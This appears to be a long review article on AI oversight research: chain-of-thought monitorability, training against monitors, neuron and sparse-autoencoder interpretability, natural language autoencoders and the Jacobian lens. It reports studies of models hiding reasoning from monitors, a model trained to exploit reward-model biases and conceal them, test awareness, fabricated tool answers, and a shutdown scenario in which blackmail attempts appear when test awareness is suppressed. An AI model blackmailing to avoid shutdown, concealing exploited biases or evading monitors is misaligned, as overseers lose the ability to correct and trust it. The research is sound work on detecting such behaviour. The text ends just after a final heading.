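The method also helped with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had not been degraded. Two monitors got better at predicting whether the model's reply would be unsafe. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on safe replies and on unsafe replies, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points across three safety benchmarks. But in a separate test of ethical judgments, another model's reasoning roughly doubled in length, so the benefit may come with a higher monitorability tax.

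### Improvement that nobody rewarded

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models on mathematics, code, science or instruction following, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. They tracked monitorability with hint tests, scored by OpenAI's g-mean².

In the first 300 steps, the average gain in the score ranged from 0.06 for science training to 0.17 for instruction following. The next 500 steps added less, and the score fell by 0.04 with mathematics training. Training one of the models on science made it much harder to monitor on code and sandbagging tests. Better performance did not reliably bring better monitorability. Training on very hard problems produced much lower scores than training on easy or medium ones.

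As monitorability rose, the models tended to pay more attention to the prompt and less to their reasoning when writing their answers. This is a reason to doubt the gains, because a model that copies more from the prompt into both its reasoning and its answer would score well on this test even if the reasoning had little effect on the answer. Xiong and colleagues checked for this by editing the conclusion of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed. In the larger model, the results mostly agreed with the monitorability scores, which suggests that the improvement was real. In the smaller model, the agreement varied more between subjects.

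### Should developers train on reasoning text?

The standard objection is that penalizing bad reasoning rewards both better reasoning and bad reasoning that is harder to detect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made this argument in 2022. The developer also loses a source of evidence, because a model trained to pass a monitor's checks will pass them whether or not it is safe.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* illustrates the second point with an example from Matt MacDermott. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training a model, and only 10% of them produce a safe one. A monitor passes 90% of safe models and fails 90% of unsafe ones. If the developer trains 100 models and discards those that fail, 9 of the 10 safe models and 9 of the 90 unsafe ones remain, so half of the remaining models are safe. If the developer instead trains each model to pass, and the monitor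 is easy to fool, nearly all pass but still only about 10% are safe.

This objection doesn't apply to Xiong and colleagues' result, because nobody graded the reasoning. But a developer cannot rely on a side effect that varies with the training data and later fades or reverses.

Anwar and colleagues train on the reasoning, so they only partly avoid this problem. Their reward uses no monitor or list of forbidden topics, and text that openly describes cheating can score as high as text that describes honest work. This removes the main incentive to hide. But after such training, high mutual information is no longer independent evidence that the text is readable. Developers would need a check that wasn't used in training, such as rewording the text, which would break a private code that depends on exact wording. Anwar and colleagues have not yet tested whether the gains last through further training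 or pressure from a monitor, or whether they occur in more capable agents.

The post nevertheless favours some training on the reasoning. Leading alignment training methods already reward stand-ins for what developers want, such as answers that look good to a judge, and in its view this has worked well so far. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whom the post discusses, objects even to grading answers, because it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. The post suggests using some monitors for training and holding others back for evaluation, but developers have few other things to monitor. A developer who grades only the answers can check them against the reasoning, but one who also grades the reasoning has to rely more on activations, which are harder to read.

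The effect of this pressure may depend on whether the reward for the text conflicts with the reward for the answer. The post describes a study by Kaufmann and colleagues, who classify pairs of rewards before training as conflicting, unrelated or compatible. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made reasoning harder to monitor. Their theory predicts that unrelated rewards do no harm and that compatible ones help. A penalty for mentioning cheats conflicts with tests that reward cheating. A reward for writing in ordinary language probably causes much less conflict, though that may change if a private vocabulary would help the model solve harder problems.

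Developers therefore have good reason to fix a flawed test before they penalise any reasoning about it. The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief, also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, advises companies to avoid training reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal. It does not rule out process supervision, which grades a model's steps as well as its answer, because the safety benefits might outweigh the loss of monitorability. The Forum also declines to recommend that companies publish raw reasoning, because public exposure would add pressure to clean it up. Developers can instead show customers a summary, as Anthropic does, and leave the original reasoning ungraded.

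## How are a model's own representations found?

As written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers have more reason to study activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team used to focus on breaking models down completely into understandable parts. It now concentrates on nearer-term safety work, such as catching misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words. For either aim, researchers have to decide which parts of an activation to read.

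### Neurons, directions and dictionary entries

Each layer of a transformer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and researchers usually use the word "neuron" only for the units inside it. A neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that carries information from layer to layer.

The simplest approach is to study neurons one at a time. *Curve Detectors* describes neurons in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that respond to curves regardless of colour, brightness or texture. But some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

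Researchers can also read a direction, which means multiplying every number in the activation by a chosen weight and adding up the results. Reading a single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Early work on word vectors found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain why individual neurons might still correspond to features. A network applies a nonlinear function, such as replacing negatives with zero, to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. The residual stream has no such step. If we mixed its coordinates together and adjusted the surrounding weights to compensate, the model would behave identically, so we have no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

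Even a single direction may be too simple to capture some representations. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, represents character count along a curve through six dimensions. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles from Anthropic's interpretability team, argues that most methods could adapt to features with several dimensions, but not to features that don't combine by addition and scaling.

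The third option is to train a sparse autoencoder, like the one De Santis and colleagues used, to learn a dictionary of directions. Researchers turned to dictionaries because they suspected that models represent more features than they have neurons.

### Superposition

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. The smallest useful example has three features and two neurons, so each activation is a point in a plane. The features' directions are 120 degrees apart:

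*w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (−½, √3/2), *w*₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The network stores the active features by adding their directions together. It reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and cos 120° = −0.5 with either of the others.

| Active features | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
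| 1 only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, replacing negative readings with zero removes the interference. When two are active, each reads only 0.5 although both are fully on. When all three are active, they cancel out.

Someone who looked at the neurons separately would find this confusing. The first neuron responds to all three features. The second does not respond to feature 1, and gives 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3.

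Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, exactly one is active on about 2.9% of inputs, and two or more are active and interfere on only 0.03%. If each is active half the time, they interfere on half of all inputs.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether they would learn such arrangements. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) writes the model as *x̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*), where *W* compresses the features *x* into fewer dimensions, *W*ᵀ reads them back out, and ReLU replaces negatives with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when features were often active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. When each was absent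 90% of the time, it arranged all five in a pentagon.

A network doesn't need superposition if it has a dimension for every feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a similar model with as many dimensions as features did not use superposition at any level of sparsity. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of features shared dimensions once 30% of the inputs were zero.

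Large networks could represent far more features this way. A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. These experiments show that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear which findings carry over to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a model uses superposition, researchers need a way to recover the separate features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation *x* and computes

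*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*₀) + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*ₐ*f* + *b*₀

The list *f* is usually several times longer than *x*. Each column of *W*ₐ is a direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of *f* gives how much of that direction is present. The terms *b*₀ and *b*ₑ are learned offsets. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. In the plane with three features, a dictionary of three directions can represent *w*₁ as one active entry, even though both neurons also carry information about other features.

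The penalty also makes the autoencoder's feature values too small. If it represents *w*₁ as *a* times the correct direction, the loss is (1 − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is smallest at *a* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature that is fully present gets a value of 0.9 instead of 1. An alternative called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries.

An SAE needs no labels in advance, so it can find features that researchers did not think to look for. But the features it finds depend partly on the researchers' choices. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems. A feature can split into finer ones, as when a larger dictionary replaces "dog" with several breeds. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one, so that the "dog" feature does not activate on poodles and an overseer relying on it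 would miss them.

The reconstruction also leaves out some of what the model uses. Researchers measure how much this matters by replacing the real activation with *x̂* and running the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time made a language model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation across layers requires several SAEs, which could make the model's predictions even worse.

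Published scores often made this look minor. If a model's prediction loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.5 with the SAE and reaches 12.0 when researchers zero the activation, the SAE "recovers" 95% of the loss. But the remaining 0.5 is large at that level, because lowering loss from 2.0 to 1.5 takes far more computing power than lowering it from 5.0 to 4.5. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, agreed in reply but cautioned that converting losses into computing power is hard. He also thought SAEs could be useful anyway.

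### Testing a finding by intervening

A feature that is active whenever a text mentions Texas may not affect what the model does next. To find out, researchers change the feature and see whether the output changes as expected. They can ablate it (set it to zero or to its average value) or steer with it (make it stronger or weaker). Using the average is often safer, because a value of zero may never occur when the model runs normally.

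Arora and colleagues used ablation to find out which neurons make Meta's Llama 3.1 8B continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They measure the model's preference *m* for the correct verb, then keep a small set of neurons *C*, called a circuit, and set the other neurons to their average values. The circuit's faithfulness is

(*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

where *M* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with all its neurons ablated. If the three preferences are 3.6 for the circuit, 4 for the model and 0 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 0.9. They then do the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. If the preference is still 2, half of it survives without the circuit, so the researchers have missed something. With about 200 neurons, the results on both tests were nearly perfect.

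They also traced how a version of the model answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 influential neurons. They chose 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering changed the top answer for every group except "state". Across 50 such questions, changing just one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases.

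Steering a neuron, which means artificially raising or lowering its activation, shows what the neuron can do, which may differ from what it normally does. The anonymous *Neuron Persona Library* raised and then lowered the activation of each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, and asked the model who it was each time. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Steering one neuron made it claim to be a smallpox virus, but that neuron may normally have nothing to do with smallpox.

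### The return to neurons

Anthropic (2023) judged in *Towards Monosemanticity* that neurons in language models were not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in its small test model scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could explain it. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable after all. A neuron's positive and negative activations can mean different things, so Cammarata counts them separately as two "poles". In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles appeared to have one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

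Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and thinks researchers often mistook neurons whose jobs had grown for polysemantic ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron had unrelated jobs. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure is preliminary and depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

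*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reports more specific tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few small networks called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised prediction loss by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

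AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, a model used the descriptions to simulate neurons' strong activations token by token. Substituting the simulated values for ablated neurons repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

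In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. The two topics are connected by the neuron's output, since it adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

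That figure counts occasions when a neuron acts, while Cammarata's 90% counts poles, so the two measure different things. The "John" neuron might have two jobs in a count based on inputs alone.

Arora and colleagues found that earlier studies favoured SAEs partly because they compared SAEs with the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of choosing neurons closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because they are part of the model.

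The results so far are useful for safety work but not exceptional. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons beat keyword search at detecting harmful text but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

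### Objections to the neuron results

One objection is that a model can have understandable neurons and still use too many of them for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to Goodfire's 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, an overseer of the largest model would have hundreds of thousands of labels to consider for one token. Arora and colleagues concede something similar about their circuits.

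The post also questions Goodfire's choice of model. A component called the router sorts tokens before they reach the experts, so the experts' neurons may look selective partly because they receive a narrow range of text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. The authors haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the routing depends less on the token. They plan to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

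testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which texts researchers tried. The post suggests trying gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. These matter to an overseer because misbehaviour may appear in unusual situations, where descriptions based on ordinary text are least reliable.

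Others accept the findings about neurons but not the conclusion that superposition was a mistake. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in MLP neurons, because using it everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, neurons may be a good unit of analysis inside the MLP, but researchers would still need directions or dictionaries to read what passes between layers.

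Evidence from across model sizes is also mixed. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) studies "Rosetta neurons", which behave similarly in separately trained models. Their number grows roughly as the total neuron count raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by about 60%. Rosetta neurons also become more selective as models grow, while other neurons remain less selective.

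This suggests that researchers will be able to reuse a shrinking share of what they learn about one model's neurons when they study another's. It doesn't refute Cammarata, since a neuron that exists in only one model may still have a clear function. The language models in the study are also older than those Cammarata examined.

### Do representations become clearer and then alien?

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted years ago that models' representations would change as the models became more capable. Models of middling ability would pass through what he called a valley of confused abstractions, because they could not yet form the right concepts. More capable models would form clearer concepts, and models that surpassed human ability would form increasingly alien ones.

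Cammarata's image models give some evidence against the valley. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Changes to the architecture raised the share to 99% or 100%, without changing the model's size or training data. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. Smaller models had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had a neuron for each kind.

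So the confusion seems to have come from architecture rather than a lack of capacity. But size is an imperfect measure of ability, and "broadly legible" is the judgement of a researcher who had spent months studying neurons. These models also learned to sort images into categories that people chose, which makes them less likely to have alien concepts.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, May 2026) tested interpretability on people without that experience. It used SAEs to extract features from six vision models. Two had learned from labelled categories, and the other four were foundation models, which learn from images alone or with captions. The study analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants, who saw example images for a feature and then either clicked where it would appear in a new image or described it in words.

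| Model | Training | Finding the feature (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled categories | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled categories | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
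| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. That would fit the last stage of Olah's forecast. However, features were easier to interpret when they covered a small part of the image and when the model grouped things into broad categories as people do. Many of the harder features may therefore have been difficult to interpret because they were spread across the image, rather than because they were alien to people.

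The study found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance, but six models are too few to rule one out. The estimated correlations for classifying images and for outlining objects in them were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, which is consistent with a real tradeoff.

The earlier *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine vision models and also found that larger models and datasets did not improve interpretability. But Colin and colleagues later found that its multiple-choice test was flawed. With nearly useless example images, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, when guessing should have given 50%.

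This evidence supports only part of the forecast. Dravid's shared neurons become clearer with scale, but the predicted valley does not appear in Cammarata's models. None of these studies compares models below and above human ability on the same task, so the prediction about alien concepts remains largely untested.

### Someone still has to label what was found

Researchers can find a neuron or direction without using human concepts, but they need those concepts to describe what it means. Even the claim that 90% of poles have one main function depends on what people count as one function. For example, a neuron that responds to similar idioms in two languages could count as having one function or two.

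Human concepts also affect which findings researchers report. Arora and colleagues' 23 Dallas neurons form tidy groups partly because the researchers chose neurons with meaningful descriptions. The other 234 neurons that influenced the answer are harder to explain in terms of Texas and capitals.

Models now write most of the labels, because there are too many neurons for people to examine. This saves human effort, but the labels aren't necessarily reliable. The *Neuron Persona Library* notes that Claude Haiku wrote its labels and that nobody has checked them. The automatic description of when the "John" neuron fires did not mention John.

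A label can also pass a test without being precise enough for monitoring. If a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and its label is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, the label will produce about 50 false alarms for each real case. A label may also miss a rare use. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron that is mainly about Colorado but sometimes about tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would be right most of the time but would miss the tornado passages.

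People's confidence is not a good check either. In Colin and colleagues' study, participants were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at finding its features and agreed least about what those features were.

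## Can a model's internal states be translated into words?

Some researchers train a language model to read a whole activation and describe it in ordinary sentences, rather than labelling neurons one at a time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced Anthropic's version of this approach.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

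The method uses a target, a describer and a rebuilder, which all start as copies of one language model. Only the target stays fixed.

1. The target reads some text, and researchers record its activation *h* at one token, about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They rescale *h* to a length of 1.
2. The describer gets a fixed prompt asking for a description, with *h* inserted where one of the prompt's tokens would normally go. It writes a few short paragraphs.
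3. The rebuilder, which has only the layers up to the one that produced *h*, reads the description and outputs an estimate of *h*, written *ĥ*.
4. The error is ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The rebuilder learns to reduce it by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the error in the rebuilt activations with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the rebuilt activations give 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. Anthropic's versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

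This score doesn't require the text to be readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from unmodified copies of the target, the describer wrote nonsense, and the text in some runs became garbled even as reconstruction improved. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained the describer to imitate these guesses before the main training, then used a penalty to keep its writing close to that style. They found little sign of steganography, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

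### What the descriptions revealed

On five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative as training progressed, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A reader with the original text could probably have done as well, so these tests don't show that the descriptions add anything to the text.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model has but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, an essay writer's native language or the period in which a book was written. The model guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, for almost every way of phrasing the question. This advantage may not last as models improve, because Claude Opus 4.8 guessed much better than Qwen from the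 text alone.

The method has also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

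The best-known finding is that a model's activations can show signs that it suspects a test. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It didn't say that it suspected a test, but a description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic reports similar signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

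To get these percentages, the researchers described 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if even one description mentioned a test. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware from these mistakes alone. The observed rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The method can also undercount, as it did on the blackmail test, where it found less awareness than the model openly expressed. The rates are therefore better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often a model suspects a test.

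Anthropic also tested the method in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers in training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor tried to discover the motive behind these habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools.

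The auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from two-thirds of the way through this model mentioned individual biases but not the motive. When the auditor could search the documents that had planted the motive, searching them worked well by itself, and the autoencoder added nothing. The method seems most useful when an overseer doesn't know what to look for and has no incriminating data to search.

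### Good reconstruction does not make a description true

The central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* is that good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the text describes it accurately. Suppose the describer wrote "Norwegian fishing" whenever the target read about greyhounds, and at no other time. The rebuilder could learn to restore the greyhound activation from those words, so a false description would earn a high score.

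*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a robustness study showing that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when its descriptions are implausible. The experimenters trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. One autoencoder's describer started from Claude's sincere guesses, and the other's started from statements that Claude had made false on purpose. After training, the first autoencoder explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, but 99.3% of the second describer's statements were implausible, meaning that they did not fit the text Qwen had read.

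The first describer was not much better. Only 7.6% of its statements were plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. Both describers usually got the last word of the text right, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. The target was a small, older model, and Anthropic's describer for Opus 4.6 did better. About 64% of its statements about themes were plausible, but only 24% of those about details. Its reconstruction was worse than either Qwen pair's, which is another reason not to treat the reconstruction score as a measure of truth.

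Lek and colleagues found the same problem in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. For each autoencoder, more than 75% of the claims in its descriptions were unsupported by the source text or contradicted it. One description of a text about a singer's real name gave three different names, all invented. When the researchers retrained the method on three models, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. The descriptions also became more useful for answering questions about the text, so they gained real information along with false detail. Lek and colleagues propose a different reward that limits the growth in false detail but does not remove it.

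One cause may be that training never requires a description to rule anything out. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the rebuilder as a stand-in for a sympathetic human reader. It picked the description of the right activation over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time, which with 35 cases is about 1.5 standard errors above chance. Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true, which Lek's results make doubtful. Still, an overseer usually needs the finer distinction, because she already knows which transcript she is reading and wants to know whether the model meant to delete the test or to fix it.

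### What can check a translation

The easiest check is to compare a description with the text the target model read. This catches invented names and quotations, but it cannot show whether claims about the model's plans are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for repeated themes and give little weight to single details.

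A stronger check is to edit the description and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and about half the time it produced the intended new rhyme. In a similar experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made the model more likely to give an odd number when its prompt rewarded even ones.

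An intervention can show that a state affects behaviour without showing that the description of the state is right. When Anthropic studied test awareness, it made prompts more realistic and steered the model towards or away from awareness, and the measured rate of test awareness changed as expected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The results therefore don't establish that the state is a belief about being tested.

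Another approach is to ask whether a description helps someone predict what the model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

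They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Adding descriptions from natural language autoencoders did not improve its predictions over the transcript alone, and neither did sparse autoencoders or question-answering models. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools have helped people audit models trained to hide something, perhaps because the transcripts in those cases revealed less.

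Bazzani and Mossing built tests in which the truth about the model is known. In one, Qwen3-8B had to look something up with a broken tool, and they kept the cases where it invented an answer without admitting it. Some descriptions of the model's activations in those cases referred to "mock" or "fake" records, while such descriptions appeared only about 1% of the time for honest transcripts.

The researchers also added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The descriptions became more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When the researchers had applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions avoided errors by being vague. Given a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the original describer wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the reward throughout produced only "likely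 university setting". Also, once developers have trained a describer to be accurate about the text, that accuracy is weaker evidence that it describes the model's reasoning accurately.

Checking every token would take a lot of compute, because each activation's description is hundreds of tokens long. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text reduces the compute needed. Bazzani and Mossing found that this helped reveal fabrications spanning several tokens but diluted information concentrated at a single token.

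### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

A describer can invent details because it is a language model with its own knowledge and habits. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from July 2026, avoids this by replacing the describer with a fixed calculation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the lens to find the representations that a model is ready to put into words.

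The calculation starts by asking how a tiny change to an activation would change the model's final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. The table of these effects is a Jacobian matrix. Researchers average it over positions in 1,000 texts to get a matrix *J* for each layer, then multiply by the matrix *W* that the model normally uses to turn its final activation into word scores. For an activation *h*, the lens gives

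softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

The averaging separates what a representation means from how the model uses it in one prompt. Suppose that increasing one number in the activation raises the score for "spider" at a rate of 2 in one text and 4 in another, and changes the score for "eight" at rates of 6 and −6. The averages are 3 and 0, so the lens links that number to "spider" but not to "eight". The score for "eight" rose in the first text only because that text asked about legs.

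This gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction. There are more words than dimensions, so the directions could describe almost any activation. But only about 25 are meaningfully active at once, and the paper defines the J-space as the set of points you can reach by adding positive amounts of a small number of directions. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, and for a median of 6% to 7% in the representation of a single concept.

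That small part, the J-space, has a large effect on what the model can report. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped its representation of that sport for another. The new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space part, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest, which held about 93% of the variance. The J-space also carries reasoning steps that the model doesn't state. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Swaps of this kind worked on 70% of two-step questions.

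To see which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers removed its ten most active directions at each token across a band of layers. They left in place the directions for words the model was about to say.

| Task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Result with the J-space heavily suppressed |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment or grammar, finding an answer in a passage | Almost unchanged |
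| Translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets | Well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Two-step reasoning without writing | Close to zero |
| School mathematics | Held up much better with written reasoning than with direct answers |

The mathematics result fits the argument that a chain of thought serves as working memory, because writing down the steps made the J-space less necessary.

The lens has also provided evidence about test awareness without relying on a describer. In a blackmail test, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's J-space before it replied. When researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. So the model's suspicion was restraining it in a few cases, although it usually refused for ethical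 reasons even without that suspicion.

### What the J-space leaves out

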